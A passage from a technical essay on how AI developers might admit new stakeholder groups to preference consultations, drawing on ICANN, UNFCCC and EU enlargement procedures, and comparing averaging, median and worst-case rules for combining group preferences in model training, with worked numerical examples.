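3. The stakeholder group that the applicants want to join has 90 days from the filing to accept or reject them, with written reasons.
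4. The board can ratify that decision by a simple majority or reject it by two-thirds. If the stakeholder group fails to decide in time, the board decides by itself.
5. After a rejection by the board, the stakeholder group has 60 days to think again. It may send back the same decision, which the board can then overrule by two-thirds.
6. Accepted applicants become candidates. They have six months, with one automatic extension of another six, to show that they can do the work.
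7. The stakeholder group and the board then decide on full recognition in the same way as before.

The tests for a candidate mostly measure effort. It must take part in at least two working groups and attend half of their meetings, write at least two policy statements, and double its support to 32 organisations or 70 individuals. ICANN gives it conference lines and meeting rooms in the meantime. If it misses the deadline, its candidacy ends and it must start again from the first stage.

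A review had recommended that any applicant who followed the published process be admitted by default. In 2017 the working group decided that there was no presumption of admission, because a candidate has to prove itself by taking part.

GNSO records list petitions from before 2011 for constituencies of not-for-profit organisations, consumers, city domains, internationalised domain names and "CyberSafety". Under ICANN's bylaws, petitioners had to show that they would improve policy-making and would represent their stakeholders worldwide. Only the not-for-profit petition has succeeded. Its backers wanted a constituency to deal with the practical problems that charities and similar bodies have with domain names, rather than the civil-liberties questions that occupied the existing noncommercial constituency. Critics of the CyberSafety petition, filed in February 2009, saw it as an attempt to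 make ICANN regulate online content, which they thought was outside its remit.

GNSO records show only one application under the two-stage process. In August 2012, the Cybercafe Association of India applied to form a constituency for cybercafés and other places with public internet access. The Noncommercial Stakeholder Group concluded at the first stage that the application did not meet the criteria, and asked the board to ratify the refusal.

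One refusal isn't enough to show that the criteria are too strict, but the voting rule favours existing groups. On a board with 16 votes, confirming a stakeholder group's refusal to admit an applicant takes nine votes, while overturning it takes eleven. The stakeholder group also judges whether the applicant duplicates its own constituencies, even though a new constituency would compete with them for attention and seats.

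### Constituencies at the UN climate talks

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) admits non-governmental organisations as observers, and most of them belong to constituencies. Constituencies have no vote in the negotiations, but their members get speaking time in plenary sessions, extra badges when access is tight, and invitations to small workshops.

According to UNFCCC's *Non-governmental organization constituencies* (2022), the system started with two constituencies, one for business and one for environmental groups. Local governments followed in 1995, indigenous peoples' organisations in 2001, researchers in 2003 and trade unions in 2008. The women's and youth constituencies gained full status in 2011. The ninth, for farmers, was still provisional in May 2022 while officials reviewed its request. Farmers could already take part with provisional status, whereas an ICANN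 candidate has to earn full rights first.

The nine constituencies match the "Major Groups" that governments named at the Rio+20 summit in 2012, and they cover about 99% of admitted organisations. A lesser status, the informal group, is open to admitted organisations whose theme the constituencies don't visibly or adequately cover. The secretariat recognised faith-based organisations, parliamentarians and education groups as informal groups in 2014.

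People with disabilities took much longer to gain recognition. Their caucus was still forming in 2022, and the secretariat recognised it as an informal group only around the end of February 2026, according to CBM Global's *Global Breakthrough* (2026). By then, the effort had lasted nine years and had the support of more than 120 organisations, according to European Disability Forum's *Persons with disabilities gain recognition in climate negotiations*. CBM Global and the European Disability Forum are still asking for a full constituency. Nine years is a long wait for the lower status, given that the definition of an informal group strongly implies that the existing constituencies don't serve such a group well enough.

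Crowding may be part of the explanation, since each new group leaves less room for the others. In a 2022 background note, the UNFCCC secretariat counted 3,047 admitted observer organisations. The first thousand were admitted over 14 years and the third thousand over four. For the 2021 conference in Glasgow, observers nominated about 30,000 people for some 10,000 places, and organisers received 1,248 applications for about 240 side events.

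The same note shows that a group can be admitted without it being clear who speaks for it. Two networks represent the environmental constituency, yet 82% of the environmental organisations at Glasgow belonged to neither. An AI developer who admits a community through its best-known association may face the same problem. If most of the community's members have no link to the association, the developer could use the association's annotators to train the model on a minority's preferences and label them as the community's.

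### Temporary limits on new members of the EU

The European Union has the opposite worry to ICANN's reviewers, that new members could block decisions. All its governments must agree before a country joins, and many later decisions also need unanimity, so each new member gets a veto. In May 2026 the European Commission (2026) repeated its view that unanimity will be even harder to reach in a larger Union. European Western Balkans' *European Council to discuss enlargement policy reforms on 15 October* (2026) reported that France, Germany and the Netherlands feared new members might change governments and then block policies, as Hungary did under Viktor Orbán.

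In June 2026 those three countries, with Belgium and Luxembourg, proposed a discussion of temporary limits on new members' voting rights. The limits would apply especially where the EU needs unanimity, and the paper gave enlargement, foreign policy and the long-term budget as examples, according to Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Nemačka, Francuska i države Beneluksa predlažu ograničeno pravo glasa za nove članice*. European Pravda (2026) relayed a report by Reuters, which had seen the paper, that Hungary's experience was part of the motive. The enlargement case is close to the worked example above, but here the earlier members fear that a newcomer would block some candidates as well as admit others.

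The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, responded on 6 October with a milder scheme that would let new members vote from the start. According to The Brussels Times' *EU sets framework for expansion, hints at tougher safeguards for new members* (2026), future accession treaties would contain an "institutional safeguard" against serious backsliding, and in the worst cases this safeguard could suspend a country's votes in the Council, where ministers adopt laws. The procedure could also cut funding and would be available for 15 years after a country joins, as Euronews' *New EU members face 15-year probation period after joining the bloc* (2026) reported.

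Republika English's *EU proposes easier enlargement model without bilateral vetoes* (2026) describes two more parts of the plan that affect admission. New members would have to promise not to veto later entrants over bilateral disputes, a kind of binding promise that the models of clubs lack. The Commission also wants qualified majorities, not unanimity, to decide the intermediate steps of accession talks, though the final decision would still need every government's agreement. Governments had already rejected "reverse membership", under which a country would join early and receive some of its rights only after meeting all the criteria.

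EUalive's *Enlargement review* summarises the main objection, made by Corina Stratulat of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. All members have the same obligations, but under the plan the means of enforcing them would depend on when a country joined. Sanctions against a newcomer would take effect unless a qualified majority of the Council rejected them. Suspending an older member's votes would still require the other governments to agree unanimously that it had committed a serious and persistent breach. Stratulat accepts some difference during a transition, but thinks 15 years is too long, and recalls that a "temporary" monitoring scheme for Bulgaria and Romania ran for 16 years. She proposes strengthening the ordinary rules during those 15 years so that they can replace the special ones.

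Hungary's history supports her argument. It joined the EU in May 2004, so a 15-year safeguard would have expired in May 2019, while Orbán was still in office. A probation period covers only problems that arise before it ends. Rules for all members would avoid this gap, but existing members would have to agree to follow them too.

The Commission's proposal isn't legally binding, according to The New Union Post's *What is (and is not) in the pre-enlargement policy reviews* (2026). Governments began discussing the clauses in late October, with Montenegro the first country they had in mind, according to The New Union Post's *EU members discuss safeguard clauses for new accessions* (2026). The New Union Post's *The non-paper outlining how new safeguard clauses would work* (2026) describes the informal Commission paper that followed, which contained draft legal texts. Montenegro provisionally closed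 two more chapters of its negotiations on 6 November, according to the European Commission's *Enlargement* (2026). In early December 2026, Montenegro had not joined the Union and the safeguards were still proposals.

### What AI developers have done

AI companies have consulted the public about how their models should behave, mostly by picking a sample of people instead of inviting applications.

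Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran one of the best-documented exercises, described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024). About 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population, proposed 1,127 rules for an AI system and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The researchers turned the proposals with broad support into a list of principles, a "constitution", and trained a small model on it. Compared with a model trained on Anthropic's own list, this model showed less social bias on a standard test and did about equally well on language and mathematics.

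The voting platform, Polis, clusters people who vote alike instead of using groups chosen beforehand, and in this case it found two clusters. It then scores each statement by multiplying together the share of each cluster that agrees with it, after a small correction for low numbers of votes. A statement that 90% of each cluster supports scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and one that 80% of each supports scores 0.64.

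Suppose a third cluster joins, and half of it supports the first statement while 80% supports the second. The scores become 0.405 and 0.512, so the second statement now ranks above the first. Each new cluster multiplies a statement's score by at most one, so no score can rise when a cluster joins and the others stay as they were. With a fixed cut-off, the constitution can therefore only lose principles as groups join. The earlier groups would be safe from new rules they dislike, but could lose rules that matter to them. A newcomer could not get its own concerns in unless everyone else shared them.

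A small community may also never appear as a cluster. If it makes up 1% of the population, a representative sample of 1,000 contains about ten of its members, and clustering will probably place them in the larger group that votes most like them. The developer may then not learn that the community exists, even if the sample was fair to every individual.

In 2023, OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* programme gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of collecting public views on AI behaviour. In 2025, the company asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to rank model answers and explain their choices (*Collective Alignment*, 2025). It compared the results with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI adopted some of the changes the comparison suggested, put off others and declined the rest. It gave reasons for some of these choices.

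Both companies published more about how they gathered opinions than about how new people could be added. Neither exercise included a way for an overlooked community to apply, a deadline for an answer, or anyone outside the company who could reverse a refusal. A new sample can include people the last one missed, but the developer chooses when to take one. ICANN's procedure may be slow and favour insiders, but applicants know what to file and when to expect a reply.

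### Designing an admission procedure

Most of the choices in these cases also apply to an AI developer who wants to accept applications. A sensible starting criterion is that a new group should have a stake in the system's behaviour and should not already be covered by existing groups. The second condition also makes it harder for one group to gain by presenting itself as several. ICANN lets applicants propose redrawing existing constituencies to remove any overlap with their own, which would be useful when a new group is really part of an existing one.

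Unlike ICANN, AI developers can test directly whether a new group has distinct preferences. They can show the same pairs of answers to members of the new group and of the closest earlier group, and compare their choices. If 60% of one group and 50% of the other prefer an answer, the developer needs about 385 independent choices from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. ICANN's minimum of 35 individuals could produce that many choices by answering 11 questions each. But one person's answers tend to resemble each other, so the developer would need more people. It would also have to allow for people who choose differently when they see the same case again.

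A statistical test shouldn't be the only way for a group to join. A group that agrees with the others on nearly every prompt may differ on the few that matter most to it, and an average over all prompts would hide that. The developer should let applicants name the prompts on which they expect to differ, then test those prompts on new people. Demanding hundreds of comparisons from a community that can't pay annotators would also be unfair. The developer should pay for the collection, an approach suggested by ICANN's support for candidates.

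If a group joins provisionally, the developer should specify what is provisional. It could start by measuring how well the system serves the group and publishing the results, without yet changing the shared policy. It could then give the group full weight in training but no vote on admitting others. The group would lose little, and this would remove the main fear in the models of clubs, which is how new members would vote on later admissions. Withholding weight in training is harder to justify, because the group's members have to live with the system's answers in the meantime. Either restriction should have an end date and rest on reasons that would also justify restricting an earlier group.

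What happens when a deadline passes matters as much as its length. If a candidate group runs out of time, ICANN ends its candidacy, but if a stakeholder group fails to decide in time, the decision passes to the board. The EU's plan for sanctions treats silence as consent. A developer could apply the same rule in the applicant's favour, so that a group that has met the published criteria joins after, say, six months unless the reviewers give written reasons against it. The people who cause a delay would then bear its consequences. A poorly staffed review might let in groups that it should have refused, so the developer would need a way to correct mistakes later.

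Applicants who are refused should have the right to appeal. In ICANN's constituency process, a stakeholder group can ask for reconsideration when the board rejects its decision, but a refused applicant can only apply again. Earlier groups have an interest in refusing applicants, and so does the developer, who pays for data and retraining. An outside panel would be better placed to hear appeals, provided it can order a new review or an admission rather than only give advice.

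Leaving is harder for a group consulted on an AI system than for a member of a club. A country that leaves the EU stops following its laws, and an organisation can drop its UN constituency whenever it likes. But if a group withdraws from an AI system's consultations, its members may still use the system or face decisions that others make with it. The developer then has to choose between keeping old data that the group no longer endorses and training without any record of what the group wants. When admitting a group, the developer could agree that the group may withdraw its data if it leaves, and that the developer will keep measuring how well the system serves the group's members. The same agreement should cover what happens if the group splits, since both parts may claim the original place.

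## Choosing how to combine the groups, and why worst-case weights jump

Once the developer admits group D, it has to turn four groups' preferences into a single value of x. Pooling everyone's comparisons and training as usual is itself a way of combining them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes such training as a voting rule that developers adopt without saying so. Even a small step in preparing the data can change the rule. Training on the raw choices ranks answers by Borda count, but many developers first reduce the choices on each pair of answers to a majority verdict. Training then ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. With 9% of the people, D could change a verdict only where the other groups are almost evenly split.

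### Averages, medians and worst cases

The averaging rule picks the policy with the smallest weighted average loss, w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + w_KL_K, where the group weights w sum to one. In the running example, the natural weights are the groups' shares of the population. Because each loss is a squared distance, the best x is the weighted mean of what the groups want, which is 0.345 before D joins and 0.395 afterwards.

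The weighted median minimises the average distance instead of the average squared distance. At most half of the people want less than the median, and at most half want more. Here it is 0.4, group B's preference, both before and after D joins. The median also gives nobody a reason to exaggerate. If D claimed to want 1.0 instead of 0.9, the median wouldn't move, while the average would rise to 0.405. But the median needs options that lie along a line, and most of what a language model does can't be arranged that way.

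The worst-case rule picks the policy that minimizes the largest group loss. With squared distances on a line, this is the midpoint between the two most extreme groups. The extremes are A and C before D joins, which puts x at 0.35, and A and D afterwards, which puts x at 0.55. If D claimed to want 1.0, x would rise to 0.6, so exaggeration is much more effective here than under averaging.

The table shows each group's loss before and after D joins. D's "before" figures are the losses its members would experience while the developer ignores them.

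| Group | People | Wants x to be | Loss under averaging | Loss under the worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.2 | 0.021 → 0.038 | 0.023 → 0.123 |
| B | 35 | 0.4 | 0.003 → 0.000 | 0.003 → 0.023 |
| C | 25 | 0.5 | 0.024 → 0.011 | 0.023 → 0.003 |
| D | 10 | 0.9 | 0.308 → 0.255 | 0.303 → 0.123 |

Adding D increases A's loss under both rules, but far more under the worst-case rule, where it rises more than fivefold. C benefits under both because adding D moves x in C's direction.

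The worst-case rule guarantees that no group's loss exceeds a certain level. That level cannot fall when a group joins, because any policy's largest loss over four groups is at least its largest loss over three of them. In the example, it rises from 0.023 to 0.123. An individual group can still gain when another joins, as C does, so the worst-case rule, unlike the egalitarian solution, is not population monotonic.

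### The worst-case rule as a game

Ramesh and colleagues write the worst-case rule as a game between two players. One chooses the policy to minimize the weighted average loss, while the other chooses the group weights to maximize it.

Suppose the weights start at the population shares, which gives x = 0.395. D has the largest loss, so the second player puts all the weight on D. The first player then sets x to 0.9, which makes A the worst-off group, so all the weight moves to A and x drops to 0.2. The play settles only when A and D each have half the weight. The best x is then 0.55, where A and D have the same loss and the second player can't gain by moving weight between them.

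Two conditions describe this resting point:

- For every group g, α_g × (L_max − L_g) = 0, where α_g is the group's worst-case weight and L_max is the largest loss. A group whose loss is below the largest must have a weight of zero.
- The slopes of the groups' losses, multiplied by their weights, sum to zero. At x = 0.55, A's loss rises by 0.7 per unit of x and D's falls by 0.7, so they need equal weights.

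This is why C's weight falls from one half to zero when D joins. Before that, C tied with A for the largest loss. At x = 0.55, C has the smallest loss, so any weight on it would lower the average that the second player is trying to raise. The weight measures how much a group constrains the policy at the optimum, not how well the policy suits the group.

The weights can jump even when the policy hardly moves. If D wanted x to be 0.49, C would still be at the upper extreme with a weight of one half, and x would be 0.35. If D wanted 0.51, all of C's weight would go to D, yet x would only rise to 0.355. A developer monitoring the weights would see C's weight fall from one half to zero, although nobody would notice a change in the assistant. The policy can also move while the weights stay the same. If D wanted 1.0 instead of 0.9, A and D would still have a weight of one half each, but x would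 be 0.6 instead of 0.55.

The first condition also lets the developer test a new group without retraining, by measuring the group's loss under the current worst-case policy. If that loss is no larger than the current largest loss, the policy is still optimal with the new group included. For example, adding ten people who wanted x to be 0.3 would leave the worst-case policy at 0.35, while averaging would shift from 0.345 to 0.341.

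Ramesh and colleagues proved that a resting point exists when training adjusts only the model's final layer, which makes the losses convex, or bowl-shaped. Convexity also limits how many groups are needed to determine the outcome. If the developer can adjust d numbers, the worst-case rule amounts to making a ceiling t as low as possible while keeping every group's loss at or below t, a problem with d + 1 unknowns. *The discrete yet ubiquitous theorems of Carathéodory, Helly, Sperner, Tucker, and Tverberg* (2017) covers the result that in a convex problem with n continuous unknowns, some set of at most n constraints gives the same optimum as the whole list. So d + 1 groups are enough to determine the outcome, which means two groups when there is one adjustable number, however many groups the developer serves.

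That limit means little for a large model, because with billions of parameters, d + 1 is far more than any plausible number of groups, so every group could be tied for worst-off. The losses also aren't convex, and *A scenario approach for non-convex control design* (2014) constructs a small non-convex problem in which every constraint matters, however many there are. Zero weights can still occur in a large model, because the condition that produces them doesn't depend on d, but nobody can predict how many groups will get one.

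### When groups grow or split

A new group may grow after it joins. If D grows from 10 to 90 people, the size-weighted average rises from 0.395 to 0.608. The worst-case policy stays at 0.55 because the rule doesn't use group sizes. The median moves to 0.5 and stays there until D has 100 people, then jumps to 0.9 when the 101st joins.

Splitting a group changes the result when the developer gives every group the same weight regardless of size, as in Srewa and colleagues' averaging baseline, described below. In the example, equal weights put x at 0.5 after D joins. If D then registers as two groups of five people who all still want 0.9, x rises to 0.58. Under size-weighted averaging or the worst-case rule, the split would not change x.

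| | Average, weighted by size | Average, equal weight per group | Weighted median | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before D joins | 0.345 | 0.367 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| D joins with 10 people | 0.395 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| D grows to 90 people | 0.608 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| D, with 10 people, splits into identical halves | 0.395 | 0.58 | 0.4 | 0.55 |

The worst-case rule is stable when groups grow or split into identical parts, but its result shifts when a single outlying group joins, however small. Size-weighted averaging is stable when a small outlier joins but shifts as groups grow. Which is safer depends on whether the developer expects more growth or more outliers. Changes will mostly come from growth if the assistant is spreading quickly in one country, and from outliers if it takes applications from small communities.

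The worst-case rule no longer resists splitting if the two halves of a group want different things. Suppose half of D wants 0.85 and the other half wants 0.95. If D counts as one group, with its members' losses averaged, the worst-case policy is 0.552. If the halves count as two groups, the policy rises to 0.575, because the rule now considers the loss of the half that wants 0.95 separately. Under size-weighted averaging, splitting D doesn't change the policy.

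Wu and Bodhwani warn that coarse groups hide differences between their members, while fine ones add sampling error. The worst-case rule makes that error worse because it uses the largest estimate, so some groups will rank among the worst served by chance. Suppose ten groups are equally well served and the developer measures each group's loss with a standard error of s. The largest of the ten estimates will be about 1.5s too high on average. If the developer divides the same data into a hundred groups, each estimate is noisier, and the largest will be about 8s too high.

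### MaxMin-RLHF

The best-known attempt to train a language model by the worst-case rule is *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024). It starts with a theorem that its authors call an impossibility result. They define a group's alignment gap as the difference between the reward that the group gets from its own ideal policy and the reward it gets from a policy trained on everyone's pooled comparisons. The gap is at least

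constant × ε × (1 − η)

where η is the group's share of the feedback and ε measures how much more distinctive its preferences are than those of the other groups. For equally distinctive groups, the lower bound for D, with 9% of the people, is 1.4 times the bound for A, with 36%.

The word "impossibility" slightly overstates the theorem. Whenever groups have different ideal policies, any single policy must fall short of at least one group's ideal. This is also true of a policy trained by the worst-case rule, which can only change which groups are affected.

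The method has two stages. The first finds the groups, since the data may not label them. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each model on the choices of the raters assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The second stage finds the group that benefits least from the policy, improves the policy for that group alone, and checks again.

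In a small experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write film reviews for simulated raters, of whom 80% wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced long, positive reviews, while the worst-case method produced short, positive ones. The conflict was mild because the majority hardly cared about length and the minority hardly cared about sentiment, so one review could please both groups, which isn't true of A and D.

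Larger tests used Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. A single reward model for two groups of equal size predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times larger, the reward model predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

The researchers then compared the trained models' answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B. On one pair of groups, the worst-case model won 57.5% of the comparisons by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. A model trained on a single reward from data with a ten-to-one ratio won 55% and 45%. The worst-case method learned from equal numbers of users in each group, so the fairer comparison is with a single-reward model trained on balanced data, which won 56% and 52%. Against that model, the worst-case model improved the win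 rate for the worse-served group by about five points on this pair, about three on another, and less than one on a third. With only 50 test prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about seven points.

These experiments give stronger evidence that pooling neglects a minority than that the worst-case remedy works. They also involved only two groups at a time, and no group joined partway through, so they don't show how the method behaves when the worst-off group changes.

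### Softer rules

Ramesh and colleagues concede that the worst-case rule may be too conservative and reduce average performance. The usual compromise is what philosophers call prioritarianism. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines it as maximising a weighted sum of utilities that gives the worst-off group more weight but still counts the others.

Power means do this with one adjustable number. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) combines rewards as (w₁r₁ᵖ + … + w_Kr_Kᵖ)^(1/p), with p at most 1. This is the weighted average at p = 1, and it approaches the smallest reward as p falls towards minus infinity. At p = 0 it is the geometric mean, which *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) lists as Nash welfare.

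For losses the exponent runs the other way, from 1 up to infinity. With size weights, the running example gives these results after D joins:

| Exponent on losses | 1 | 2 | 10 | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best x | 0.395 | 0.470 | 0.537 | 0.55 |

Each of these policies is also the best policy for an ordinary weighted average with suitable weights. At an exponent of 2, those weights are 59% for A, 37% for D, 3% for B and 0.5% for C. The power mean keeps C's weight from being exactly zero, but adding D still cuts it from 41% to 0.5%. Xiong and Singh's method uses the link with averages to solve the power-mean problem as a series of weighted-average problems.

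They also consider "consensus", where each group sets a requirement and the policy should meet all of them. Suppose each group in the example demands a loss of at most 0.04. Any x from 0.3 to 0.4 satisfies A, B and C, but D needs x to be at least 0.7, so no value satisfies all four. The developer can then relax the requirements equally until some policy meets them all. This is equivalent to using the worst-case rule, which gives x = 0.55.

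Ramesh and colleagues propose mixing the two objectives directly:

(1 − χ) × average loss + χ × largest loss

At χ = 0 this is averaging, which gives x = 0.395, and at χ = 1 it is the worst-case rule, which gives x = 0.55. With size weights, the optimum stays at exactly 0.55 until χ drops below about 0.31, because A and D tie there. Moving x down from 0.55 raises D's loss by 0.7 per unit, while the average loss falls by only 0.31 per unit, so a modest χ is enough to keep the optimum at 0.55. At χ = 0.2 the optimum is 0.496.

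The weights are more predictable than the policy because each group keeps at least (1 − χ) times its population share. At χ = 0.5, C's weight is therefore 11%, even though x is still 0.55. Neither χ nor the weights show how far the policy will move, so a developer who wants a smaller jump in the policy has to try several values of χ and look at the resulting policies.

*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) tested a related idea on three small models. The models had to match the survey answers of different countries and of different groups of Americans, with a separate model's predictions used in place of each group's answers. The paper compared averaging the group rewards, using only the lowest one, and applying a new rule that gives more weight to groups that have been doing badly while still counting every group. The new rule improved the worst-off group's score by up to 28% over averaging.

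It also usually beat the lowest-reward rule on the worst-off group's score. No policy can beat a true worst-case optimum on that measure, so training with the lowest-reward rule probably never reached it. Srewa and colleagues combine rewards question by question, and the policy that maximizes the lowest reward on each question can differ from the one that does best for the group with the lowest average. Following one group at a time may also have slowed learning. In one exception, a ranking task with American groups, the lowest-reward rule raised the worst-off group's score from 0.285 to 0.294 but lowered the average over groups from 0.499 to 0.434.

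A developer can also set limits instead of blending. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies whose feedback to collect on a fixed budget. It proves that if the groups don't overlap and one selection can meet every group's minimum, then for some positive group weights, a selection that meets every minimum is best under a plain weighted sum, but those weights can be hard to find. In the running example, the developer could promise that A's loss won't exceed 0.09, which caps x at 0.5, and apply the worst-case rule within that cap. D's loss would then be 0.16 instead of 0.123. This promise fits the earlier suggestion to limit how much existing groups can lose and is easier to explain to A than a value of χ.

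### Measuring loss from each group's own best

The worst-case rule depends on where the zero of each group's loss scale is set. Suppose D's measured loss were 0.2 higher at every value of x because its raters often choose at random. The averaging rule would still choose the same x, since adding a constant doesn't change which x is best. The worst-case rule would move x from 0.55 to 0.69, even though no policy can remove the added loss.

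This could easily happen with preference data. The average DPO loss can fall to about 0.2 on pairs where 95% of a group's members agree, but no policy can get it below log 2 (about 0.69) on pairs where they choose at random. A worst-case rule applied to raw losses may therefore favour the group with the noisiest raters.

The usual remedy is to subtract from each group's loss the lowest loss it could have under any policy, then minimise the largest of these differences, called regrets. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) gives an example with one noisy population and one noiseless one. Minimising the worst-case loss gives a predictor that is 0.21 worse than the best available for one of them, although another predictor is never more than 0.03 worse for either. Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*,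 studied predictions for a population that differs somewhat from the one in the data. They proved that minimising the worst-case loss can give much larger regret than necessary, by a factor that grows with the number of dimensions, though it does as well as the alternatives when the two populations differ very little.

Excess loss takes more computation. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) had to estimate the lowest possible loss for every population while also training the shared model. For language models, that can mean training a separate policy for each group. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) notes that methods which give each type of rater its own reward have to train one policy per type. Admitting D would require another training run before the developer could measure D's excess loss.

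Using excess loss can also be unfair. If a model writes poor Icelandic whatever the developer does, the best attainable loss for Icelandic speakers is high and their excess loss is low, so the rule would count them as well served. Excess loss makes sense when the best attainable loss is high because of careless raters or real disagreement inside a group, but much less when the cause is a weakness in the model. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) instead measures how much each person gains compared with a random choice between two answers. That measure would at least show that the Icelandic speakers gain little.

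### When different users can get different answers

The running example uses one x for everyone. If the assistant knows which group a user belongs to, it can use 0.2 for A and 0.9 for D. Ramesh and colleagues put the group's name in the prompt, and proved that if the policy can be any function of the prompt and the group, the worst-case solution gives every group its own best policy. The groups then compete only for the model's limited capacity.

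Membership is harder to handle when groups overlap. A user may be both a nurse and a Norwegian speaker, and K overlapping groups can produce up to 2ᴷ combinations, most with very little data. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a method that learns one policy for all the combinations from a single comparison per user. The policy has a simultaneous guarantee for every group, measured against the best fixed mix of answers for that group. This is stronger than the guarantee from the worst-case rule, which protects only the worst-off group.

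Their measure is distortion, the welfare from the group's best fixed mix divided by the welfare that its members actually get. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08, against 1.28 for a method that serves everyone the same mix. With unlimited data, the guarantee approaches

(b/2) × (eᵇ + 1)/(eᵇ − 1)

where b measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. This is about 1.08 at b = 1 and 2.5 at b = 5. More reliable choices give a worse guarantee because they hide how strongly people feel. Someone who always picks the better answer looks the same whether the difference is large or trivial.

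Adding a group to the list takes little extra data under this method, since the data requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Small groups are the harder problem, because a group's error bound shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from it, so D's would be about twice A's. Many decisions also can't vary by user, such as a public chatbot's default for people who haven't signed in, so the developer still needs a rule for combining groups.

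### Whether the jump is fair

A's members might complain that ten newcomers have moved x by 0.2, four times as far as averaging would have. If D had a single member, averaging would put x at 0.350 and the worst-case rule would still put it at 0.55.

An egalitarian would answer that D's members were badly served all along, and the jump only shows how badly. Averaging leaves them with a loss of 0.255, nearly seven times A's. C also has no reason to complain that its weight fell to zero, since it is now the best-served group.

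The disagreement is old. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) recounts how the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing who they would be. Rawls thought that they would protect the worst-off position, while Harsanyi thought that they would maximise average utility. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 110 people in the example has a one in eleven chance of being in D. Moving x from 0.395 to 0.55 would raise that person's expected loss by 60%, from 0.040 to 0.063.

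Harsanyi's argument seems stronger for a setting like x. The losses are moderate, and 75 of the 110 people would be worse off at 0.55 than at 0.395. The worst-case rule also strongly rewards exaggeration, which matters because an AI developer learns what groups want mostly from what they report. But Harsanyi's argument assumes the losses are comparable and complete. If too few warnings put D's members in hospital while too many merely annoy A's, squared distance is the wrong measure, and a corrected average would also move towards D.

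Rawls applied his rule only to "primary goods", not to everything people might want. A developer could similarly use the worst-case rule, or a mix with a high χ, only for prompts where a bad answer can do serious harm, such as questions about medication or self-harm, and use size-weighted averaging for tone, length and other matters of taste. Adding a group with unusual tastes would then change little for the earlier groups, though adding a group at unusual risk could still change a lot.

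## Setting the new group's weight during training

Under the averaging rule, the developer gives D a fixed weight of 9%, its share of the population. Training under the worst-case rule is harder because nobody knows the right weights in advance, so they have to be learned while the model is changing. The usual approach is to raise a group's weight whenever the model does badly on that group's data. This can work well for a fixed list of groups, but a small group that joins late may get almost no weight, or nearly all of it because of one mislabelled comparison.

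### How the weights move

Ramesh and colleagues call their method Group Robust Preference Optimization, or GRPO. The abbreviation more often stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated reinforcement-learning method in which a "group" is a set of answers to the same prompt.

The method starts with a weight for each group and then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group at random, with probability proportional to how much data it has, and draw one of its comparisons.
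2. Compute the model's loss on that comparison, and multiply the group's weight by exp(η × (N/N_g) × loss). Here η is a step size, N is the total number of comparisons and N_g is the number from this group.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they sum to one again.
4. Train the model on the comparison, multiplying the usual gradient by N/N_g and by the group's new weight.

Steps 2 and 3 are a multiplicative weights update, a standard tool in game theory and online learning. The factor N/N_g makes up for drawing small groups less often. A group with 1% of the data is drawn in 1% of the steps, but each of its comparisons counts 100 times as much. On average, a group's weight therefore grows at a rate that depends on its loss, not its size. If two groups start with equal weights, the ratio between their weights after many steps is exp(η × the difference in their accumulated losses).

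### The test on five countries

Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2B, a small open model, using survey questions answered by people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Each country had between 309 and 712 questions. The prompt named the country, the chosen answer was the one most people there gave, and the rejected answer was another option picked at random.

After a round of imitation training, the researchers compared ordinary preference training with the group-weighted version over five random seeds. The group-weighted version had a lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-served group, and a smaller gap between that group and the best-served one. Groups 2 and 5, on which the model was least accurate before preference training, gained weight, and the other three lost it. The researchers don't say which countries these are, but they would be Egypt and Japan if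 the numbers follow the order in which the paper lists the countries. Japan had the most data of the five, so in that case the weights were not just favouring small groups.

The step size in this test was only 0.0000005, but one comparison still changed a country's weight by 0.4% to 1% at the start of training because the loss was so large. The researchers had replaced the DPO loss with a squared loss called identity preference optimisation. With their settings, it starts at about 2,500 per comparison, whereas the DPO loss starts at log 2, or about 0.7. A developer can't copy a step size from another project without checking the scale of the loss and the sizes of the groups.

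In simulations with two groups that differed only in size, fixed weights inversely proportional to size did almost as well as the adaptive ones. The adaptive weights had a clearer advantage when one group was also harder to learn. If a new group is small but otherwise similar to the others, fixed weights are probably the better choice, since they can't grow uncontrollably during training.

### When the list of groups grows

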